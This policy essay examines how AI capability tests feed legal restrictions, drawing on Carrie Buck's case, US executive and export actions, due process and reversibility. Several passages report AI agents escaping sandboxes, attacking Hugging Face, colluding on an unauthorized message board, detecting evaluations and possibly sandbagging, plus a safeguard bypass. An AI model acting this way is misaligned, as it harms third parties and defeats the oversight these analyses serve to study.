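People taking an intelligence test know that it is a test, but testers would often prefer that a model not detect one, because its behavior might change. Neat instructions, invented company names or implausibly easy opportunities to misbehave can reveal that a task is a test.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for signs of this before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The figure doesn't show that the model acted on that possibility, and it comes from tests of conduct, not ability, but it does make good behavior in such a test less reassuring.

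A model might deliberately do badly on a capability test. Courts can check a prisoner's IQ score against school records from before the crime, but a new model has no such history. Testers can read the reasoning it writes as it works, but a model that left its suspicions about the test out of that reasoning would be harder to catch. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

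### Did scores foretell the July 2026 breach?

The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents began as a test of hacking ability, according to *The Hugging Face Incident*, an explainer based on public records. OpenAI therefore already had reason to think its agents might be able to break into computers. But it could not have predicted from a hacking score that they would leave the test and attack another company.

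Their earlier conduct, on tasks unrelated to hacking, was a better warning. On 8 May, two months before the breach, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. The agent tried to compromise one of its few tools to get outside. Four days later, another agent that could not reach a file left a message asking other agents to upload it.

The breach also involved cooperation, which a test of one agent working alone does not measure. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board. According to the explainer, about 700 of the 1,206 agents for which data exist took part. When agents share passwords and discoveries, one agent's success can help hundreds of others, so an average score for agents working alone may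 badly understate what a group can do.

If nobody had noticed the breach, any answers the agents stole could have counted as solved tasks. A score based on stolen answers would normally be worthless, but here the cheating demonstrated the ability OpenAI wanted to measure.

AISI had a similar incident during a hacking evaluation. It had given agents internet access so that they would have the tools of a real attacker, and a few of them took action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and then tightened its controls on internet access. The tighter controls protect the public but may make the tests less like the attacks they are supposed to predict.

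### Why success is better evidence than failure

A high capability score is better evidence of ability than a low mental age is of inability, because people can fail tasks they are able to do. Carrie Buck may have failed tasks because she was frightened or exhausted. But if a model breaks into a well-protected server during a test, it has the ability to break into that server, whatever intelligence is. Justice Alito argued that high IQ scores are more likely than low ones to be accurate, and the argument is stronger for AI models.

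High scores can overstate a model's ability. The developer may have trained the model on the test's answers, or a flawed grading program may accept bad work. Testers can check for both by writing new tasks and reading the transcripts.

Showing that a model lacks an ability is much harder. If a model fails at something 20 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. At that rate, another 20 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of including at least one success. The model might also succeed with a better set-up, as Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest. Errors in capability testing are therefore more likely to let a dangerous model pass than to flag a harmless one, which is the opposite of the risk Carrie faced.

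Capability scores have their clearest advantage over mental ages at the first of the four steps from a score to a legal action, the accuracy of the number. METR publishes enough data for Fithian and ErnestScribbler to recalculate its results, whereas the court in Amherst received only a total, which nobody could rescore. At the second step, a hacking task is at least a sample of hacking, while a mental age task such as repeating four digits backwards is not a sample of managing one's own life.

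The advantage mostly disappears at the third step, the forecast of harm. Virginia relied on a false theory of heredity, but nobody has an equally well-defined theory linking a model's test results to harm, and the laboratory trial suggests that a model with impressive scores can give little practical help. The fourth step depends on the remedy. Sterilization reliably prevented births, but the state had no sound reason to regard those births as harmful. Withholding a model that can help make a weapon would prevent a real harm if nobody steals it and no competitor releases one like it.

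### Bands, several tests and slower trials

The simplest improvement is to replace a single cut-off with bands. With 100 independent tasks and a cut-off of 70%, a score of 79 or more puts the whole 95% confidence interval above the cut-off, and a score of 60 or less puts it below. A score from 61 to 78 would lead to more testing. With 1,000 tasks, that middle band would shrink to between about 67% and 73%.

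Bands account only for sampling error, so evaluators also recommend checks on what the score means. The Oxford-led review advises benchmark designers to define the ability they want to measure, plan for the possibility that models have already seen the questions, and analyze the models' errors. Fithian suggests publishing diagnostic plots beside each time horizon so readers can see where the curve fits badly.

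Using several tests is more helpful if they have different weaknesses. Written questions may reward memorized facts. A trial with novices may understate what a model can do, because novices may use it badly. In the computer-based biology trial, the models often did better alone than with a novice's help. A test in which experts try to get a model to complete a whole dangerous project would avoid both problems, though the experts might succeed partly through their own skill.

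Trials with people are also slow. The laboratory study ran in the summer of 2025 and appeared the following February. At the pace METR now reports, time horizons would more than triple over that period. Officials would have to judge a new model with quick tests, then use trials to check later whether those tests had predicted anything. If benchmark scores matched novices' success in the laboratory across several generations of models, a high score for the next model would be much stronger evidence of danger.

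## Who produces the evidence, and can a developer contest it?

Most evidence about what a new AI model can do comes from the company that built it. Outside evaluators and government testers add evidence of their own, but they usually depend on the company for access. In June 2026 the US government began to set up a testing system with a classified cut-off. A developer that disputed a result would have lawyers, its own experts and the means to repeat the test, while Carrie Buck had none of these. Members of the public who thought the government had cleared a dangerous model would find it much harder to object.

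### Who runs the tests

Developers know their models best. They can test unfinished versions, switch off safeguards that would hide an ability, and search the training data for leaked test answers. But they also lose money when a bad result delays a release, and they choose what to publish, apart from what the state laws make them disclose. A company that reports a dangerous ability in its own model is usually acting against its interest, so that report deserves more trust than a reassuring one, although a frightening result can also be good publicity.

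Outside evaluators have less to gain from a model's release, but they need the company's permission to test the model beforehand. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR published it. METR does not charge AI companies for its evaluations, but other evaluators do, and they may lose the next contract if they displease a client.

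The best evidence on how payment affects inspectors comes from pollution control. Factories in Gujarat, India, used to choose and pay their own environmental auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was above it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants they audited cut pollution. A state that requires audits of AI developers could copy this design.

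Government testers have no product to sell, and they can use classified knowledge of weapons and hacking. In the United States, a small unit of the Commerce Department, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has done most of the government's testing. Its parent institute earlier signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), those agreements left out some leading developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

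### A classified cut-off

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of testing how well models can hack. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, decides whether a model meets that threshold after consulting other officials.

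The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers, under which a developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and can help choose those partners.

Under the order, a test result changes a model's official category more directly than under the EU's AI Act or the state laws. The consequence is mild, because a developer can decline to take part and the order states that nothing in its section on testing authorizes compulsory licensing. But the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer that disagreed with the NSA could not rely on it in court. The EU's Act at least lets a company submit arguments against its model's classification.

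The Congressional Research Service warns that the framework could miss dangerous models if major developers refuse to join, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. The thirty-day review is long enough for automated tests, but the laboratory trial with novices took eight weeks. The threshold covers only hacking, so a model that excelled at biology but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

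The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but it did not release the document, the testing metrics or a starting date (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also would not say who had seen the framework (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Stan (2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*) writes that the large companies had read it, but that open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use, had mostly been left out of the preview. A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked for the framework to be published. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that it was still unreleased.

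Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes abuses of executive power, requested the framework under freedom-of-information law and then sued. The government sent it 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found little in them except that two White House technology officials had joined the discussions. The group's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that secrecy encourages corruption and "mistakes that could be avoided with greater transparency".

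### The testing center and the White House

CAISSI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, reports that the center got a new director in April and lost him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has since filled in. The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

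In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a news website, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

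Critics fear that officials will soften the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center influence and money. The critics' fear is reasonable, but the center was never independent the way a court is, since the commerce secretary also works for the president. The halt to publication is the more serious change. If the center published its methods and results, outsiders could notice when a finding did not fit the data, whoever its staff reported to.

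### Why keep the tests secret?

A developer that knew the questions could train its model on them, and if it knew the cut-off, it could aim for a score just below it. Tests of hacking ability may include unrepaired software flaws that a criminal could exploit. Foreign spies could also use detailed results to identify the model most worth stealing, and the results might reveal what the NSA itself can do.

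Withholding one measurement can make a large difference. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal paper on how the government might classify dangerous AI research, describes how physicists in the United States withheld some of their nuclear results in 1940, including one showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, turned to heavy water instead and never obtained enough.

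These are good reasons to hide test questions, unrepaired flaws and detailed results, but not to hide who decides, how large the margin of error is, what follows from a positive result or how a developer can object. Medical licensing boards in the United States keep their exam questions secret but publish the topics and the passing score. Whether to publish the cut-off for hacking is a harder question, because developers have more control over a model's score than a student has over an exam result. Even so, officials could tell a developer privately where its model stood.

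Collecting the evidence in one place also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal systems that hold sensitive details about models would attract malicious actors.

### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order on voluntary testing, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic said it could not block only foreign nationals at short notice, so it withdrew both models worldwide.

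The evidence came from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. They had found a way around Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about, and that other public models had the same weakness.

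Neither side denied that someone had bypassed the safeguards, but they disagreed about what the bypass showed and how much harm it could cause. A neutral laboratory could have resolved part of this disagreement by testing Fable and its competitors on the same tasks, but neither side described such a test.

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs an export license. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department does not publish these letters, and it gave the public neither its reasons nor its legal basis. Bloomberg obtained and published the letter four days later. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the letter cited a rule about foreign military intelligence but did not explain which military uses the models made possible. The essay also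 says the letter came without warning. If Sacks was right, Anthropic had at least an informal warning, though his account does not mention a hearing.

More than 100 security experts asked the government to lift the restriction. In a letter reported by Ortutay (2026) in *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic*, they argued that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". They also asked for an "open, scientific and transparent process" in future. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

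On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later, Anthropic announced that the restrictions were over. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Fable returned to general use, while Mythos went only to American organizations the government had approved. Anthropic got Fable fully back in 18 days by negotiating.

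The episode also makes the testing framework look less voluntary. On the day of the second letter, OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would initially offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the government had approved. A company that has just seen a rival's models blocked may not feel free to refuse such a request.

### What would a court require?

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take anyone's property without due process of law, and it protects companies as well as people. Mark and Scher summarize the usual requirements as notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. How much of a hearing depends on a balancing test from Mathews v. Eldridge, a 1976 case about disability benefits. A court weighs:

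1. how much the private interest matters;
2. how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would help;
3. what the government is trying to achieve, and what the extra safeguards would cost it.

The Supreme Court let the government stop George Eldridge's benefits before a full hearing, partly because it considered the medical reports behind such decisions routine and reliable. An AI company could argue that capability scores are neither. A model's score can rise from 70% to 100% when testers change the set-up, and giving the company the transcripts would let it find such a problem within days. The second factor therefore favors a hearing before the restriction begins, unless there is an emergency.

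The developer must first show that it has a legitimate claim to the property at issue, because the Constitution does not protect a mere hope of getting it. A developer whose model is already on sale or licensed has a stronger case than one still waiting for approval. Mark and Scher advise legislators to specify when a developer's claim begins and to let licenses expire unless the developer renews them.

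The scope of the hearing depends on how the law defines the trigger. In Bell v. Burson (1971), Georgia suspended the licenses of uninsured drivers who had been in accidents and could not post security, without considering fault. The Supreme Court held that Georgia had to consider fault before suspending a license, because liability was central to its law. But in a 2003 Connecticut case, a man on the state's public sex offender register wanted a hearing to show that he was no longer dangerous. The Court held that he was not entitled to one, because the law put people on the register for their convictions alone.

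If Congress restricted "dangerous" models, a developer could use the hearing to argue that its high-scoring model was safe. If Congress instead restricted all models above a certain score, the developer could probably dispute only the score, like a driver accused of being over the alcohol limit.

Courts allow the government to act first in an emergency and hold the hearing later. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize spoiled food from a warehouse without a prior hearing. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat an imminently dangerous model the same way. This approach is sensible if a prompt hearing follows and the testers have kept their records.

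A company keeps its right to reply even when the government relies on classified evidence. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by Chinese nationals, to sell its wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled two years later that Ralls should have received notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, but that the government could withhold the classified evidence. This right would help a developer little if the whole test was classified, unless the court appointed a lawyer or expert with a security clearance to examine it.

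Judges normally require a federal agency to explain its decisions, and they can overturn those that are arbitrary or exceed the agency's powers. But the law behind the June letter exempts export-control decisions from the main statute on judicial review, so challengers have to argue that Commerce exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution. The compulsory power that officials used therefore gave the developer less protection than an ordinary licensing law would.

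Mark and Scher call the due-process risks of an approval system "negligible". That may be true of a carefully designed system, but officials do not always follow required procedures. In a separate dispute, a federal judge held that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic by labeling it a supply-chain risk, and had denied the company due process before doing so. Mark and Scher also warn that courts may treat restrictions on models as restrictions on speech. The government would then need clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and it would bear the burden of justifying a refusal. A compulsory version of the secret threshold would have trouble providing clear standards.

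### How certain must the government be?

In Addington v. Texas (1979), a mother had asked the state to commit her son to a mental hospital indefinitely. The Supreme Court required "clear and convincing" evidence that he met the legal criteria, a standard between showing that he probably met them and proving it beyond reasonable doubt. The Court rejected the lower standard because he had much more to lose from a mistake than the state did. It thought proof beyond reasonable doubt was too much to ask, since psychiatric diagnosis is seldom that certain.

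The reasoning can be put as a formula. Let *R* be the harm of restricting a safe model and *I* the harm of failing to restrict a dangerous one. If the restriction works, it does more good than harm on average when the probability of danger is above:

*R* ÷ (*R* + *I*)

If wrongful restriction and wrongful inaction are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the usual standard in civil cases. If wrongful restriction is three times as bad, the threshold is 75%, roughly what many judges understand by "clear and convincing" evidence. If wrongful inaction is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%. Officials should therefore need much more evidence to dissolve a company than to impose a one-month delay, even when they fear the same catastrophe.

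A developer probably could not insist on the Addington standard. Addington concerned a person's physical freedom. In Steadman v. SEC (1981), the Supreme Court allowed regulators to bar a man permanently from parts of the investment business under the ordinary civil standard of proof. Congress could choose a higher standard for the harshest penalties, as it has for some other sanctions.

A demanding standard of proof also works only if someone contests the evidence. The judge in Amherst heard witnesses for only one side, so he might well have found the case against Carrie clear and convincing.

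### Carrie Buck's hearing and Anthropic's dispute

| | Buck trial, 1924 | Testing under Order 14409 | Commerce's letter to Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tested? | Apparently the Colony's staff, whom nobody named in court | The NSA and other agencies | Researchers at Amazon |
| Who could see the test? | The court heard only the total | Officials with clearance, who share results "as appropriate" | Amazon, Anthropic and the government |
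| Who could answer it? | Carrie's lawyer, who did not question the score | The developer, with no right of appeal under the order | Anthropic, in public and in private talks |
| Who paid for the answer? | The Colony | The developer | Anthropic |

The most important difference, in the last row, is that Carrie Buck's opponents paid her lawyer, whereas Anthropic pays people to defend it. Anthropic could also examine the alleged flaw in its own model and publish its account the same day.

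Small developers have far less at stake than Carrie Buck did, but they are less able than large ones to contest a result. A group that gives its model away may have no lawyers and little computing power to repeat a disputed test. If it also has not seen the framework, it cannot tell whether its next model is likely to cross the threshold.

Members of the public have even less opportunity to take part. They cannot see the tests, and they were not included in the talks in June. The customer who sued could at least ask a judge to lift a restriction. Someone who believed that officials had wrongly cleared a model would probably have no case, because the Supreme Court held in Heckler v. Chaney (1985) that courts should not normally review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. In 1924, nobody spoke for Carrie, while the state claimed to speak for the public. An AI developer can speak for itself,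 as can the government, and the two may reach a private settlement that suits them better than it suits everyone else.

### Proposals for independent checks

The NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the government has the expertise and authority to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while federal agencies keep the final decision. These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on money from the developers whose models they assessed. The federation admits that another step would take time and resources but considers the burden manageable.

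That would solve only half the problem, because the research centers depend on government contracts, many from the Defense Department. They would be independent of AI companies but not of the officials whose decisions they were checking. Publishing their error rates and any disagreements with the NSA would help, even if the test questions stayed secret. The federation also wants the government's standards institute to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, which would take little work and reveal nothing about the tests.

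The Carnegie Endowment's November report, *Trust but Verify*, favors letting companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. It calls on California to increase the number of people and organizations able to do the checking, and to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. This approach need not delay a release, but officials may discover a false claim only after the model is in use. It also assumes that the state can afford experts as good as the companies' own. The report discloses that one of its contributors now works for Anthropic and one of its advisers for OpenAI. Readers can take these ties into account, but the ties also suggest how hard it may be to find qualified people with no connection to the industry.

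Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gone further than the Carnegie report. In an essay that Rozenshtein quotes, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment showed unacceptable risks. He also wanted "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The June letter, which came days later, showed why a developer might need them.

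Federal procedure could take longer than any of these tests. Mark and Scher calculate that an agency may need up to 208 days to get permission to collect new information from companies, and would have to repeat the process when it updated its safety requirements. At the pace METR reported in November, the length of the tasks models can complete would nearly quadruple in 208 days. The paper therefore asks Congress to exempt AI rules from several procedures, including the public comment period for proposed rules.

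The delay is a problem, but the comment period is one of the few chances for the public to take part. Congress could keep the comment period for the lasting parts of the system, such as who tests, how much error is acceptable and how to appeal, and let the agency change its test questions without one.

Money is a smaller obstacle. Raising CAISI's budget to match its British counterpart's would cost about $70 million a year, less than half the estimated cost of training one model at California's compute threshold in 2024.

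## Which mistakes can be undone?

If officials wrongly delay an AI model, its developer loses time and money. If a court wrongly dissolves the developer, winning an appeal years later may not bring the company back. After Virginia sterilized Carrie Buck, it could not restore her ability to have children. But failing to act can be just as irreversible, because no authority can retrieve a dangerous model that thousands of people have downloaded, or revive people killed in an attack it made possible.

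### From a form to an operation

The table ranks the possible measures from easiest to hardest to reverse, based on how much a company or person could recover if the finding behind a measure proved wrong. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

| Measure | What reversal restores | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reporting | The company stops filing | Staff time, and any secrets that leaked |
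| Delay | Training or release goes ahead | Time, and perhaps a lead over rivals |
| Deployment block | Customers can use the model | Sales, and customers who went elsewhere |
| Recall | The model returns to the market | The same, plus work that users had built around it |
| Destruction of weights | The company can train a similar model, if it has the data and money | The original model and the cost of replacing it |
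| Dissolution | The owners may get some money | The organization |
| Prison | The prisoner goes free | Years of life, many of them with family |
| Sterilization | For Carrie Buck, nothing | The ability to have children |

The ranking is by reversibility, not severity. A five-year block could hurt a company more than destroying an old model it no longer sells. Dissolution and prison are hard to rank, since a prisoner can be released after an appeal and a dissolved company usually cannot reopen, but losing years of one's life is worse than losing a company.

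Even mild measures impose a burden while they last. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports OpenAI's estimate of a 20% compute overhead for checks the company chose to add. That overhead would end as soon as OpenAI dropped the monitoring.

### Eleven days at OpenAI

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent was training on a search task with a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot service. According to the company's report, quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed the repair and tested its defenses further.

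OpenAI then told teams of agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training on 1 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data-compression tool used in a lot of web software, so the exercise also helped people outside OpenAI.

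The pause had a real competitive cost, OpenAI said in November, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch story. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months gives a rough idea of its size. While a company stops for *m* months, the time horizon at the frontier grows by a factor of:

2^(*m* ÷ 3.6)

The growth is about 7% over eleven days, about 30% over six weeks, and tenfold over a year. A company that stops does not necessarily fall behind by that much, since it can still study its rivals' published work and buy more chips. But a leading developer that stopped for a year could lose its place at the frontier, even if the stop were legally temporary.

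Anthropic, for example, delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

How much a pause hurts a company also depends on whether its rivals pause. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks in the summer. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* added that the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, was still on hold. Anthropic argued at the time that it did not need to pause if it followed its own safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted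 that the difference might put the two companies on separate release schedules. A pause that bound both companies would have hurt each of them less, though their customers would have waited just as long.

OpenAI also decided how long its own pause would last. Under a government order, the company would have had to persuade someone else that it had fixed the problem.

### What remained after the June block

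The Commerce Department's restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days. Fable had been on sale for three days when the order forced it offline. The law firm Steptoe advised readers not to let anything critical depend on a single model, because a team that had standardized on Fable would have lost it indefinitely and without warning. A customer who took that advice might keep paying for a second supplier long after Fable returned.

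Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, judged that Anthropic had largely recovered its earlier market position. But the company had promised to give federal authorities its most advanced models to test before release, and investors had to consider that the government might switch off the company's models again. These effects outlasted the restriction, though some of them, especially the earlier testing, may be good for the public.

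Anthropic could afford the interruption. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and it listed its shares in November. A start-up with one product and enough money for six months would spend half of it during a three-month block, and its engineers might leave before the block ended.

### Deleting a model, ending a company

Regulators have already made companies delete models, but because of how the companies obtained or used data, not because of what the models could do. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum to delete facial-recognition models it had trained on photos that users stored in its app. The next year, it required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete models built with data that a diet app had collected from children without their parents' consent.

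Everalbum said that by then it had released a newer model that did not use those photos. Losing one model need not end a business that can collect its data lawfully and train again. Retraining a leading language model might cost more than $100 million and take months, and the new model would not behave exactly like the old one.

In 2023 the FTC accused Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, of using a facial-recognition system that had produced thousands of false matches between shoppers and suspected thieves. Rite Aid agreed to stop using such systems for surveillance for five years and to permanently delete the images it had collected and the models built from them.

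Deleting a model makes sense as a way to take back what a developer gained by breaking the law. But if officials delete a model because of a capability score, their reason for deleting it no longer holds if the score turns out to be wrong. A court could instead have a neutral party keep an encrypted copy until the developer's appeals are over. Virginia's Act likewise barred surgeons from operating during an appeal. Someone might steal the copy, so this plan works better when the finding is disputed than when everyone agrees the model is dangerous.

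The accounting firm Arthur Andersen shows how little an appeal can do for a company that has already collapsed. A jury convicted it of obstructing justice in June 2002, after its staff had shredded documents about Enron, a client that went bankrupt. It stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in May 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury incorrectly. No court had dissolved the firm, but by then it had lost its clients and had about 200 employees, compared with about 28,000 in the United States before the case.

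### People and companies

A company has no body or family, so any harm to it falls on people. Its staff lose their jobs, investors lose money they chose to risk, and users lose a tool. These losses can be serious, particularly for an employee with a sick child or savings in the company's shares, but money and a new job can usually make up for much of them.

Money could not undo the sterilizations in the Buck family. Carrie married in 1932, and her only child, Vivian, died that year. Virginia also sterilized Carrie's younger sister, Doris, in 1928. According to Gould, the staff told Doris that the operation was for her appendix. She and her husband wanted children, and she learned why they had none about half a century later. By the time surgeons could reconnect women's Fallopian tubes with some success, the sisters were too old to benefit. North Carolina later paid its surviving sterilization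 victims about $45,000 each, which acknowledged the wrong but could not restore their ability to have children.

Of the proposed AI penalties, prison comes closest to causing harm that can't be undone. A person who served the full 20 years under the Sanders-Casar bill could miss a child's entire upbringing. Under federal law, the government pays people it wrongly imprisoned up to $50,000 for each year, or at most $1 million for 20 years. The money can't restore the lost time, which is a strong reason to keep the demanding standard of proof in criminal cases.

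Restricting a company can also harm other people's health. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research, as he expects, a long halt could leave some patients without a cure in time. Amodei sells AI, but the essay argues for slowing down, so he was conceding a drawback of his own proposal. But a cure is unlikely to depend on any one model. If officials block one model for a month, researchers can usually turn to another, whereas a ban on all advanced models would leave them no substitute.

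### When inaction is permanent

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language model to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had posted them for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but people had already made copies. A developer can fix or withdraw a model that runs only on the developer's computers, but nobody can fix or withdraw every copy of published weights.

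LLaMA did not cause a catastrophe, and published models have advantages. OpenAI, which sells access to its own models, argues that open models can help with cybersecurity and suit organizations that need to keep their data on their own machines. It adds that most open models compete on cost and speed rather than on being the most capable. The case for stopping publication therefore depends on the model. But if officials wrongly allow a model to be published, they cannot recall it.

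Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, faced a similar choice in 1960. A company wanted to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States, and she repeatedly asked for better evidence that it was safe. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide, relatively few of them American. If it had been safe, her delay would have kept one more sedative from patients for a year or two. Delay is harder to justify when a drug saves lives, because the deaths of patients who are waiting for it can't be undone either.

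### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible decisions, such as developing a wild valley. They found that a planner who expects to learn more should count the loss of future choices against going ahead now. Economists call the value of keeping those choices open "option value". Henry showed that planners who consider only the average of the possible outcomes will make the irreversible choice too often.

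Suppose that a dam is worth 100, and that the valley, left wild, will prove to be worth either 0 or 180, with equal chances. The average is 90, so building the dam looks better by 10. But if the planners can wait until they know the valley's value, they will build in the first case and preserve the valley in the second:

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 180 = 140

Waiting is therefore worth 40 more than building at once, as long as the delay costs less than that.

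Anthropic's researchers have applied much the same reasoning to AI. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes them as saying it would be good to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development while alignment research and society catch up. The economics blog Noahpinion suggests the time could also be used to improve security around biology laboratories.

But option value applies to both kinds of error. Publishing a model's weights is hard to undo, and so is dissolving a company or letting its researchers scatter. A short pause keeps more choices open, but patients and companies cannot get back the lost time. Economists found the same conflict in climate policy. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time, which favors early cuts, but a power company cannot recover money spent on equipment that proves unnecessary, which favors waiting. In the 1990s, Charles Kolstad showed that the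 better course depends on which effect is larger and how quickly people learn.

Waiting also does little good if nobody uses the time to learn more. OpenAI had its agents attack its defenses during the September pause, and what it learned affected its decision to resume. If the pause under the Sanders-Casar bill lasted three years and nobody tested the models during that time, the country would bear the drawbacks of waiting and still not know which models were dangerous.

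### When does a restriction do more good than harm?

Officials can also use the formula behind a standard of proof to choose between measures. If *C* is the cost of wrongly restricting a safe model and *L* is the harm that a rightful restriction prevents, a restriction does more good than harm on average when the probability of danger is above:

*C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

If *L* is 100, a pause that does 1 unit of harm is justified when the probability of danger is above 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. A permanent measure that does 20 units of harm is justified only when the probability is above 20 ÷ 120, or about 17%.

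In the earlier example of a 90% accurate test and a 1% base rate, a model that fails the safety test has about an 8% chance of being dangerous. That is above the threshold for the pause but below the threshold for the permanent measure. If the model also fails a second, independent test, the chance rises to 45%, which is above both thresholds.

The rule compares each measure with doing nothing, so passing does not mean that officials should choose the permanent measure. At 8%, doing nothing loses about 8 units on average, and permanently restricting the model loses about 18. A pause in which testers learn for certain whether the model is dangerous loses only about 1. If the testers learn nothing, officials bear the loss from the pause and face the same choice again.

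To use the rule, officials must also be able to estimate the probability and put lost sales, delayed medicines and deaths on one scale. *L* must be the harm that the measure prevents when the model is dangerous, minus the losses that the measure causes in that case. *L* may be close to zero if a competitor can soon match the model.

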